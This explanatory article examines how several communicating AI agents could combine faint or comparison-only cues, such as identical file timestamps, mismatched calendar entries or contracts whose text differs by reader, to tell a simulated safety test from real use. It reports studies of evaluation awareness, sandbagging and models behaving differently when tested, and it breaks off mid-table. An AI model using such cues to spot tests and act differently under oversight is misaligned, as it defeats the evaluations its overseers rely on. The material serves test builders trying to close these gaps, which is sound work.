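# How communicating AI agents can combine weak signs that a test is simulated

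## Simulated tests, the signs that give them away, and what one agent can tell

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, send messages and run code, taking many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Developers test agents in simulated settings, such as an invented company with invented staff, because the behaviour they most want to know about is rare, harmful or both. For example, they can check whether an agent deletes customers' backups without waiting for it to delete real ones. A simulation also lets them repeat a situation many times and change one detail at a time.

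The result of a simulated test is useful only as a forecast of what the agent will do in real use, and the forecast can fail if the agent can tell the test from real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Most of the research concerns one model in one conversation. When several agents share a simulated world and can talk to each other, each may have evidence that is too weak to settle the question alone, and some contradictions appear only when two agents compare what they saw. How much they gain by pooling evidence depends first on how much one agent can tell alone.

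### Why recognition spoils a test

An agent that takes a scenario for a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere. It may also behave worse, because it reasons that nothing in a simulation has consequences, or it may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, list all of these as ways an evaluation stops measuring what its builders intended. The problem is most awkward for tests of propensity, meaning what a model would choose to do rather than what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that propensity matters more as models reach the ceiling on capability benchmarks.

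Several experiments changed models' awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same, and the models' behaviour changed. In one, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers edited models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they removed passages about being in a test and fell when they added such passages to reasoning that lacked them, though the effect was only partial. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes a related result from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Suppressing the model's internal representation of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, including misuse, and had little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic cautions that suspicion may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also operate in real use.

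*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the largest shift, though it is the smallest study. It tested the effect of adding one line to the start of a task, telling the model that its environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an illicit shortcut dropped from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and its author calls it very tentative.

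Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap at OpenAI, where all six models they compared did worse in a safety test than in comparable real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether models respected warnings, the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's aim seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model guessed the aim correctly, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

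Hsu and Arnesen then told agents about the evaluation directly. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but naming the correct or the incorrect objective shifted success substantially in opposite directions. The evidence is limited, since the study covered six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. It is still enough to show that a builder who learns that agents recognised a test cannot simply lower the score, because the true figure may be higher.

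### The simulated office

For example, N agents in a simulated office might do the work of a small firm. One pays invoices, one arranges meetings, one answers customers, and so on. They share a file store, a calendar and a message channel. The shared state is the files, clocks, messages and records that the agents should have in common. No agent receives all of it. The simulator gives each one a view, which consists of the folders it may open, its copy of the calendar and the messages addressed to it. The tester has planted a temptation, such as a supplier who asks the invoice agent to skip an approval, to see what the agent does.

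A simulation cue is any observation that is more, or less, likely in a simulated test than in real use. Some cues point towards real use. For example, few people would bother to simulate a long email thread that trails off with nobody answering the question. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers cues that point towards a test. According to Infobae's account of it, stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. An environment that one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next, and replaying real, anonymised conversations does not solve the problem if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

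A private cue is one that an agent can see without hearing from any other agent. For example, the invoice agent opens the file store and finds four hundred documents, supposedly the work of six years, all created within the same minute. A comparison cue appears only when someone compares two or more agents' observations. The scheduling agent's calendar has the budget meeting on Tuesday, and the invoice agent's copy has it on Wednesday. Either entry is ordinary by itself, so an agent working alone can't detect the mismatch and has only private cues to go on.

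### How much a cue is worth

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

P(test | cue) / P(real | cue) = [P(test) / P(real)] × [P(cue | test) / P(cue | real)]

The first bracket is the odds of a test before the agent saw the cue. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the cue is in a test than in real use. As an invented example, suppose one session in five is a test, so the starting odds are 0.25. Suppose also that files with identical creation times appear in 30% of tests and in 5% of real offices, such as those that have just moved to a new server. The likelihood ratio is then 6 and the odds become 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so this fairly blatant cue raises the probability of a test from 20% to 60%.

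Several cues are easier to combine by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios than by multiplying the ratios. These log-likelihood ratios are positive for evidence of a test and negative for evidence of real use. The file times contribute ln 6 = 1.79. Fifty messages without a spelling mistake, if that happens in 60% of tests and 40% of real offices, contribute ln 1.5 = 0.41. An email thread that ends without a resolution, if that happens in 10% of tests and 30% of real offices, contributes ln ⅓ = −1.10. The total is 1.10, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3 and gives odds of 0.75, or a 43% probability of a test. Adding is valid only if the cues are independent within tests and within real use. If one text generator produced both the files and the messages, the second cue partly repeats the first.

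That total is the session's evidence score, which varies between sessions. Detectability, written d′, measures how well the score separates tests from real use. It is the difference between the average scores in tests and in real use, in standard deviations. If the score averages 0.5 in tests and −0.5 in real use, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, then d′ = 1.

The published measurements mostly use AUC (many papers write AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5. When the scores follow normal distributions of equal variance there is an exact link with d′. Take one test and one real case and subtract the scores. The difference has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, in units of the common standard deviation, so the chance that it is positive is

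AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For d′ = 1 this gives Φ(0.707) = 0.76.

### What single models have managed

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. As Li and colleagues describe it, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from evaluations and which from real use. AUC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which the model had been using tools. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* attributes the 0.83 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and puts the human baseline at 0.92. It suggests that agentic cases are easier for both models and people because the software around the agent leaks clues, such as directory structures and system configurations. A simulated office consists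 almost entirely of such software, so the same explanation would apply to it.

Li and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They thought that one fixed set of questions had underestimated some models. So for each of twelve models, they searched a pool of twenty questions for the set of up to five that best helped it tell evaluations from real use. Each transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers. AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. The transcripts and questions differ from Needham's, so the rise from Needham's 0.83 to 0.89 does not show a trend. The newest models tested were from the generation of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which later models have since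 overtaken.

The formula above converts these values into d′ and then into the share of tests a model would detect if it misclassified 5% of real cases as tests.

| Measurement | AUC | d′ | Tests caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of twelve models, Li and colleagues | 0.76 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Best model, all transcripts, Needham and colleagues | 0.83 | 1.35 | 38% |
| Strongest of twelve models, Li and colleagues | 0.89 | 1.73 | 54% |
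| Best model, agentic transcripts, Needham and colleagues | 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% |

The last two columns are rough because they treat the score as normally distributed, although a score made of five yes-or-no answers can take only six values. They still show why an AUC of 0.89 should not be read as 89% confidence in a verdict. At the 5% setting, a model with that AUC misses nearly half of the tests, and the probability that a positive verdict is correct depends on how common tests are. That probability is 91% if half of all sessions are tests, but only about 10% if one in a hundred is.

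The laboratories' own figures measure what models do unprompted, which is closer to what a test builder needs. Infobae reports that in the OpenAI comparison, models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Whatever the exact rates for each of the six models, such a remark was at least 2.4 times and at most 18 times as likely in a test as in real use.

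Anthropic's measurements mostly lack a false-alarm rate. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety document accompanying the release), Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, which was "not always verbalized". The same month, it reported significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in prior models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a result from the later card for Mythos 5.2, where a judge working from readouts of the model's internals scored awareness at 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts. The corresponding shares were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the readouts tie the awareness to a concrete choice the model made, so this count is stricter than one of mere recognition. But it gives only a hit rate, and neither d′ nor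 AUC can be calculated without a false-alarm rate. cheema's own objection is that the card gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Outside evaluators have had the same problem. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo and OpenAI, states that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. All of this evidence concerns individual models, not agents that can communicate with each other.

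### Asking, reading and probing

These numbers come from three kinds of instrument, which give conflicting results. One method is to ask the model directly, but Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question itself suggests a test. Li and colleagues reply that AUC depends only on ranking, so a question that raises suspicion equally in all cases does no harm. They concede that this defence fails if the question raises suspicion more for ambiguous real cases than for obvious tests. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. On the same transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" 0 to 5% of the time when asked about the motive behind the interaction and more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin.

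Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound on how well a model can recognize a test, reasoning that a model that can't recognize one when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That seems right for a model reading a finished transcript, provided it answers honestly, which nobody has tested. It is less clearly right for an agent inside the office, which can open another folder and collect more evidence.

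Reading the model's reasoning errs in the opposite direction, because models can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This measure misses any such reasoning that the model leaves unwritten, and the omission may be growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the same model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, about 7.8% of training episodes for two Anthropic models accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning, which may have taught the models to clean it up.

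Probing uses a model's internal activations instead of its words. A linear probe is a direction in those activations, and projecting a prompt onto it gives a score for how test-like the prompt is. Nguyen and colleagues found one in Llama-3.3-70B with an AUC of 0.829. A second probe, which generalised better, scored 0.816, while prompt length alone gave 0.584, so the probe was not just picking out long prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) got above 0.7 in each of six open models, then compared the probes with the models' output on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The correlation between probe and output never reached 0.19. This is weaker evidence of a split than it seems, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, which left the correlation little room to rise. Pushing the activations towards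 the test-like end of the probe direction made models mention testing more, so the two are connected somehow.

All three instruments also misclassify some real cases as tests. Nguyen and colleagues' probe did this with real prompts that included users' maths questions resembling benchmark problems. In the OpenAI comparison, the models' reasoning contained the same mistake in up to 23.5% of real cases. Direct questions produce the highest rates. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts, the models answered "evaluation" for 41% of transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5, 53% of those from GPT models and 60% of those from Gemini models, and the difference came mainly from writing style. A builder whose agents call the simulated office a test in 60% of runs therefore learns very little from that figure without asking the same agents the same question about a real office.

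## How private cues add up as the number of agents grows

Suppose that the agents in the simulated office can send each other everything they have seen. Real channels carry less, and agents who hear each other's opinions early may stop weighing their own evidence, so this assumption gives an upper limit on what a group could learn from its private cues. Suppose also, for now, that the observations are independent once we know whether the office is simulated or real. What the invoice agent saw then doesn't help to predict what the scheduling agent saw.

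### Faint cues that every agent sees

Write xᵢ for what agent i observes. Under independence the probability of the whole set of observations is the product of the individual probabilities. The likelihood ratio of the whole set is therefore also a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N, where ℓᵢ = ln [P(xᵢ | test) / P(xᵢ | real)]

This is the same rule one agent uses to add up several cues, applied to several agents. No other way of combining the observations separates tests from real use better than L does.

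Let each agent's score have standard deviation σ, in tests and in real use alike, and let the two averages differ by δσ, so that each agent has detectability δ. The averages of L then differ by Nδσ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of L is σ√N, and

pooled d′ = Nδσ / (σ√N) = δ√N

The evidence grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the noise grows only with its square root.

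If δ = 0.2, a single agent has an AUC of 0.56. A builder who examined the agents one at a time would probably miss this, because it takes about 200 tests and 200 real cases for an AUC of 0.56 to be two standard errors above chance. With 25 agents, d′ is 1 and the AUC is 0.76, which matches the weakest of the twelve models in *EvalDetectBench*. About 75 agents would match the strongest, at 0.89. With 100 agents, d′ is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. If they accept false alarms in 5% of real cases, those 100 agents detect 64% of tests, compared with 7% for a single agent.

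When agents differ in how well they can detect a simulation, the squares of their individual d′ values add, so pooled d′ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²), where δᵢ is agent i's d′. One agent with a d′ of 1 contributes as much as 25 agents with a d′ of 0.2. A test builder with limited time should therefore start with the agent's view that gives the strongest signs of simulation.

The psychologists Sorkin and Dai worked out these formulas in 1994 for an ideal group of human observers. *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995) compared them with how people perform. Hays showed eight students nine gauges for about a third of a second and asked whether the readings came from a distribution with mean 4 or one with mean 5. The students answered alone and then in groups that could talk freely. Group d′ rose with the number of members, as the theory predicts. But efficiency,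 the squared ratio of actual to ideal d′, was fairly high for pairs and fell as groups got larger, so larger groups fell further short of the √N limit.

### How much evidence one agent contributes

Many cues are yes-or-no facts with nothing like a normal distribution. The general measure of what one agent contributes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over everything the agent might observe:

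D(test‖real) = Σ P(x | test) · ln [P(x | test) / P(x | real)]

D(test‖real) is the average log-likelihood ratio of one agent's observation when the session is a test. It is zero if the observation has the same distribution in tests and in real use, and positive otherwise. These averages add across independent agents, so N agents in a test collect N × D(test‖real) of evidence on average.

For normal scores, D is δ²/2, or 0.02 when δ = 0.2. A typical agent with such a score multiplies the odds of a test by only e^0.02, or about 1.02. A hundred of them multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises a starting probability of 20% to 65%. The identical file times from the earlier example are much more informative, since they turn up in 30% of tests and 5% of real offices. Their D is 0.3 × ln 6 + 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.95) = 0.32. Ten agents would multiply the odds by about 25 if each had a separate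 folder with an independent chance of the same flaw.

The divergence also sets how fast errors disappear. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, give the result for networks of sensors; statisticians know it as the Chernoff–Stein lemma. Suppose the group holds its false-alarm rate below some fixed level. If all raw observations reach one place, the lowest achievable chance of missing a test falls exponentially, roughly as

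P(miss) ≈ e^(−N·D(real‖test))

The order of the arguments matters. For the file times, D(test‖real) is 0.32, but D(real‖test) is 0.20. A group therefore reduces false alarms at the rate 0.32 if it fixes its miss rate, and reduces misses at the rate 0.20 if it fixes its false-alarm rate.

The lemma correctly describes how fast the miss rate falls as a very large group grows, but it understates the miss rate for small groups. At δ = 0.2 and N = 100, it gives a miss rate of 14%, whereas the normal formula gives 36% at a 5% false-alarm rate. For 400 agents, the figures are 0.03% and 0.9%. For an office of ordinary size, a builder should use the exact calculation.

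### Rare cues that settle the matter alone

Some simulation cues practically never occur in real use. For example, a tool might return an error message that names the simulator. One such message is enough for any agent that reads it and understands it. If each agent independently has a chance q of meeting a cue like this, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 1%, the probability that at least one agent sees the cue is about 10% for 10 agents and 63% for 100, and it passes 95% at 299. This fits the lemma exactly. Real sessions never contain the cue, so there are no false alarms, D(real‖test) is −ln(1 − q), and the probability of missing the test is (1 − q)^N.

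q can be 1% even if the simulator is careful. If it makes such a slip once in 50,000 tool calls, an agent that makes 500 calls has about a 1% chance of meeting one. A hundred such agents make 50,000 calls in total, so on average they meet one slip between them. Running the same agents for twice as long exposes them to as many slips as doubling their number.

Detectability is a poor guide to cues of this kind because it compares averages, and a given agent sees nothing unusual in 99 tests out of 100. One agent's AUC is 0.505, too close to guessing for any practical experiment to tell the difference, while the AUC of the group of 100 is 0.82. The group's performance also depends on how it combines the evidence. In a vote, the one agent that saw the error message would lose by 99 to 1. If the agents add their log-likelihood ratios instead, that agent's very large term outweighs the other 99.

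### Faint cues that few agents see

In intermediate cases, a cue reaches only some of the agents and is too weak to convince any of them. Suppose a hundred agents have normally distributed scores and the group accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. In one kind of test, 30 agents' scores rise by 0.6 standard deviations. Adding up all the scores detects 56% of these tests, while using only the highest score detects 14%. In another kind, three agents' scores rise by 2 standard deviations. Adding up the scores detects 15% of these, and using only the highest detects 31%.

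The sum in this example weights every agent's raw score equally. Adding the correct log-likelihood ratios would still be best, but to compute them the agents must know what share of the group the cue reaches and how strong it is. Agents that suspect a simulation but don't know its flaws know neither the cue's reach nor its strength.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analysed this problem for statistical tests in general, with no thought of AI agents. In their model every score is standard normal if nothing is going on. Otherwise a fraction ε of the scores has mean μ instead of 0. They let the signal get rarer as N grows, with ε = N^(−β) for β between ½ and 1, and set its strength at μ = √(2r ln N) for r between 0 and 1. A larger β means fewer affected scores and a larger r means a stronger effect on each. The detection boundary is the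 strength at which detection becomes possible:

r*(β) = β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾
r*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1

Above the boundary, the error rates of the likelihood-ratio test go to zero as N grows, while below it every method ends up no better than guessing.

The plain sum fails here because the affected scores add Nεμ to the total, while the noise in the total is √N. The ratio of the two is μN^(½−β), which shrinks towards zero whenever β is above ½. For the maximum, the highest of N pure noise scores is typically about √(2 ln N), and μ is below that, so an affected score stands out only if its own noise happens to be high. The maximum still does as well as any method can when β is at least ¾, but between ½ and ¾ it needs a stronger signal than the minimum set by the boundary.

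Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same division in linear regression. The analysis of variance, a sum-type test, is essentially optimal when effects are common, and a maximum-type test is essentially optimal when they are very rare. In between, both are suboptimal and sometimes powerless. For 100 agents, this loosely means that the sum is the right choice if ten or more see the cue, and the maximum is the right choice if about three or fewer do.

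Donoho and Jin's own statistic, higher criticism, covers the range without knowing β or r. It extends a simpler proposal by the statistician John Tukey, who explained his idea with a story that Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. For agents, the calculation starts by asking how many of them saw evidence so test-like that only a share α of agents in real offices would see anything as strong. It then measures the excess over α in standard errors and takes the largest value over a range of α:

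HC = max over α of √N × (share of agents beyond level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Tukey's version used only the 5% level. His scientist gets −0.43 at that level, and a real effect should give 2 or more. Donoho and Jin added the search over many levels, which requires a higher threshold. In their simulations with 1,000 scores and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold was about 4.8, or 3.2 for a version that leaves out the smallest p-values.

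Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary. Their analysis also shows that when r is below ¼, the most informative scores are near 2μ instead of μ. Scores that high are rare, but a much larger proportion of them come from affected agents. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) lists several non-normal distributions for which higher criticism also reaches the boundary. It is unclear whether that remains true when each observation has several dimensions, as an agent's impression of a folder surely does.

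It is doubtful how much of this applies to an office of ten or a hundred agents. Donoho and Jin's main simulation used a million scores, a thousand of them shifted by about two standard deviations, and they left open whether the theory describes small samples. If six of 100 agents see a cue, the formula puts the detection boundary at a shift of about 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 1.1 for a test based on the highest score alone. A small group would therefore lose little by using only the highest score. The boundary matters most to a builder because agents cannot detect a flaw that is faint enough and visible to few enough of them, however they combine what they saw.

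### When the agents' errors agree

The reasoning so far assumes that the agents' cues are independent, which is unlikely when the agents work in one office. Suppose a real firm has just moved its files to a new server. Every agent with a folder sees identical creation times and wrongly leans towards "test". Because these cues all come from the same server move, further reports of them add no evidence beyond the first.

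A common-factor model describes this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses it for the errors of language models, and it carries over to evidence scores. Write agent i's score as

scoreᵢ = s + √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξᵢ

Here s is δ in a test and 0 in real use, U is noise that all agents share, and ξᵢ is noise that only agent i has. Both kinds of noise have variance 1, so ρ is the correlation between any two agents' scores among sessions of the same kind. Agreement that arises because both agents are right does not count towards it. When N agents average their scores, the variance of the private noise shrinks to (1 − ρ)/N, but the variance of the shared noise stays at ρ. Hence

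pooled d′ = δ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) = δ √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

As N grows, this approaches δ/√ρ but never exceeds it. *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* uses a formula of the same form for pooling equally correlated nerve cells. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds the same factor in the variance of a vote among language models.

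The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents that would do as well. Setting δ√N_eff equal to the pooled d′ gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which cannot exceed 1/ρ. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work of 1965. A builder can estimate N_eff by running many sessions of the same kind and dividing the variance of one agent's score by the variance of the group's average.

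For δ = 0.2 and an invented correlation of 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| Agents | d′ if independent | AUC if independent | Effective agents at ρ = 0.05 | d′ at ρ = 0.05 | AUC at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 6.9 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 11.4 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 16.8 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | above 0.999 | 19.6 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

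A thousand agents whose cues have a correlation of 0.05 do worse than 25 agents with independent cues, and a builder could easily overlook a correlation that small. Human groups were also affected by correlation in Hays's experiment, where their d′ fell when members' gauge readings had a correlation of 0.25.

Sharing the same information also makes a group less likely to find a rare decisive cue. Suppose 100 agents work in ten departments of ten, and everyone in a department reads the same files. A stray error message then reaches either all ten members of a department or none of them. The group has ten chances of finding such a message instead of a hundred, so at q = 1% its probability of finding at least one drops from 63% to 10%.

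A group also becomes overconfident if it treats correlated evidence as independent. Suppose the 100 agents in the table add their log-likelihood ratios as before and declare a test whenever the total implies odds of at least 20 to 1. They would mistake 0.6% of real sessions for tests if their evidence were independent, but 15% at ρ = 0.05. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies this problem in panels of language models that judge other models' answers, and shows that the amount of independent evidence a panel can provide is capped as long as the judges' errors stay positively correlated.

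### How correlated language models are

Copies of one model can make the same mistakes because they read overlapping material, such as documents from a single text generator, and interpret it with the same weights. If the model tends to take polished prose for synthetic text, every copy will be more suspicious in a real firm whose staff write well. A constant excess of suspicion leaves d′ unchanged, but suspicion that rises and falls for all copies at once from one session to the next lowers it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) makes the general point that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors, which can outweigh the gain from combining their answers.

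The available measurements cover wrong answers to questions, not whether agents recognize tests. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from one model. At those correlations, any number of copies would be worth fewer than two independent ones. This is probably too pessimistic for the office, because the samples all answered the same question, while the invoice agent and the scheduling agent look at different things.

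Mixing different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. If the same is true when models judge whether a test is simulated, newer, more capable models would each detect more but benefit less from adding more agents.

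Li and Hai (2026) studied the problem closest to "test or real?" in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four benchmarks with two possible verdicts, and let the correlation between errors differ between good and bad cases. Dropping the assumption of independent errors raised the R² of their predictions of committee losses on unseen items from 0.840 to 0.967. In their basic model, shared errors mean that majority voting still makes some mistakes however large the committee is. Similarly, agents' scores may well be more correlated in a test, where one text generator writes all the documents, than in a real firm, where many people write them.

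### What lifts the ceiling

The limit δ/√ρ applies when a test raises every agent's score by the same amount. Shared noise also moves every score by the same amount, so the group cannot tell the two apart. Neuroscientists have found the same problem in the brain, which combines signals from many noisy cells. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes noise that cells inherit from a common input and that looks exactly like the signal, so averaging over more cells does not remove it. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* tests a theory that only this component of the shared noise limits information in large populations.

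If the agents differ in how much they can detect, their differences contain information that the shared noise does not touch. Sorkin and Dai's full formula, as Hays gives it, has a separate term for this:

pooled d′ = √[ N·Var(δ) / (1 − ρ) + N·δ̄² / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ]

where δ̄ is the average detectability and Var(δ) its variance across agents. The second term levels off as N grows, but the first one doesn't. Suppose that 50 of 100 agents have a d′ of 0.4 and the other 50 see no cues at all. The average is still 0.2 and ρ is still 0.05, but the pooled d′ is 2.2 instead of 0.82. The 50 agents without cues are useful because their scores measure the shared noise, which the group can then subtract from the others' scores. To do so it must know which agents are which, and agents in an unfamiliar office might not. Hays's students managed a simpler version of this, giving more weight to members with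 more reliable gauges.

Results from real brains suggest that the ceiling may be less common than the simple model implies. Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity*, refer to theoretical work in which diversity among cells overcomes the limit. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 cells in the visual cortex of each of five mice. Earlier studies of such recordings had concluded that information levels off, but Moosavi and colleagues found that the largest components of shared noise overlap too little with the signal to impose a limit. In one mouse, information grew roughly as N^0.52. Information corresponds to the square of d′, so at that rate doubling the number of cells would raise d′ by about 20%,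 compared with 41% if the cells were independent.

Language-model agents may not resemble mouse neurons in this respect. But a builder who relies on correlation to keep a large group from discovering the simulation is assuming that every agent's view reveals it equally, and an office with specialised roles gives each agent a different view. Subtraction works best when two agents hold copies of the same record, because everything the copies share cancels, leaving only their differences.

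## Contradictions that appear only when agents compare views

A mismatch between two agents' records can be strong evidence of a test even when neither record is evidence on its own. In an invented example, one agent's calendar lists a budget meeting on Tuesday and another's lists it on Wednesday. Suppose each calendar is equally likely to show either day, both in tests and in real use. Each entry then has a likelihood ratio of 1. If two copies of an entry disagree in 2% of tests and in 0.1% of real offices, the mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.001 = 20, which would raise the probability of a test from 20% to 83%.

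The formulas for pooling private cues do not capture these contradictions. Every agent's d′ is 0, so the pooled d′ is also 0, however many agents take part. Combining opinions that the agents formed separately cannot reveal whether their records match, so at least one agent has to send another the entry itself. A builder who inspects each agent's view separately will also find nothing wrong.

### Different contents in one file

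The clearest sign that agents can find by comparing views is a file whose text differs depending on which agent opens it. For example, the invoice agent might see 30 days allowed for payment in a supplier's contract, while the purchasing agent sees 45 days in the same contract.

A simulator can produce this kind of contradiction by writing each agent's folder in a separate call to a text generator. If the builder's outline mentions the contract but doesn't specify its terms, each call makes up its own. If a language model plays the file store, a contradiction can also arise mid-session. The contract's appendix doesn't exist until an agent requests it, and when another agent requests it, the model generates a different version. A late update can also be the cause. For example, the purchasing agent changes 30 days to 45, but the other agents still see 30 because the simulator refreshes their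 folders only at the end of each round.

Whether two different texts count as a contradiction depends on what the file store guarantees. Computer scientists call such guarantees consistency models, and *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) surveys more than 50 of them. Under eventual consistency, all copies become identical if nobody makes further changes, but there is no limit on how long that takes, so an out-of-date contract doesn't violate the guarantee. Under delta consistency, every change must be visible to everyone within a fixed time Δ. If the office's file store normally updates within a minute and an agent still reads 30 days in the contract an hour after it was changed, that contradicts the store's normal behavior.

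A separate property, strong convergence, requires any two copies that have received the same changes to hold the same data. A simulator violates it when it generates the same text twice and the results differ. If both copies of the contract are version 7 but their terms differ, a delayed update can't be the cause. A builder who checks for mismatches should therefore compare version numbers as well as texts, because delayed updates and texts generated twice need different repairs.

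An agent can detect some broken guarantees alone. Viotti and Vukolić describe session guarantees, which concern what one user sees over time. For example, an agent that saves a file and reopens it should find its own changes, and a file should never go back to an older version between two readings. If the simulator breaks either rule, the agent gets a private cue.

### Times and orders that cannot both be right

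Two agents' records can also disagree about when things happened. To tell a real contradiction from a harmless difference, one needs a definition of "before" that does not depend on anyone's clock. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, supplied it. He treats the system as a set of processes, each with its own sequence of events, that communicate by messages. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, in any of these cases:

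- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The arrow means that a could have influenced b.

For example, at 10:00 the office's purchasing agent posts that invoice 118 is approved (event a). The invoice agent reads this and at 10:02 posts that it has paid the invoice (event b). At 10:05 the scheduling agent, which has read neither message, posts that the board will meet on Thursday (event c). Here a → b, because the invoice agent read the approval before posting b. Event c is concurrent with both a and b, even though it came last by the office clock.

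Three of the consistency models allow different orders of these events.

| Model | Orders that an agent may see | Must all agents see the same order? |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | a b c | Yes |
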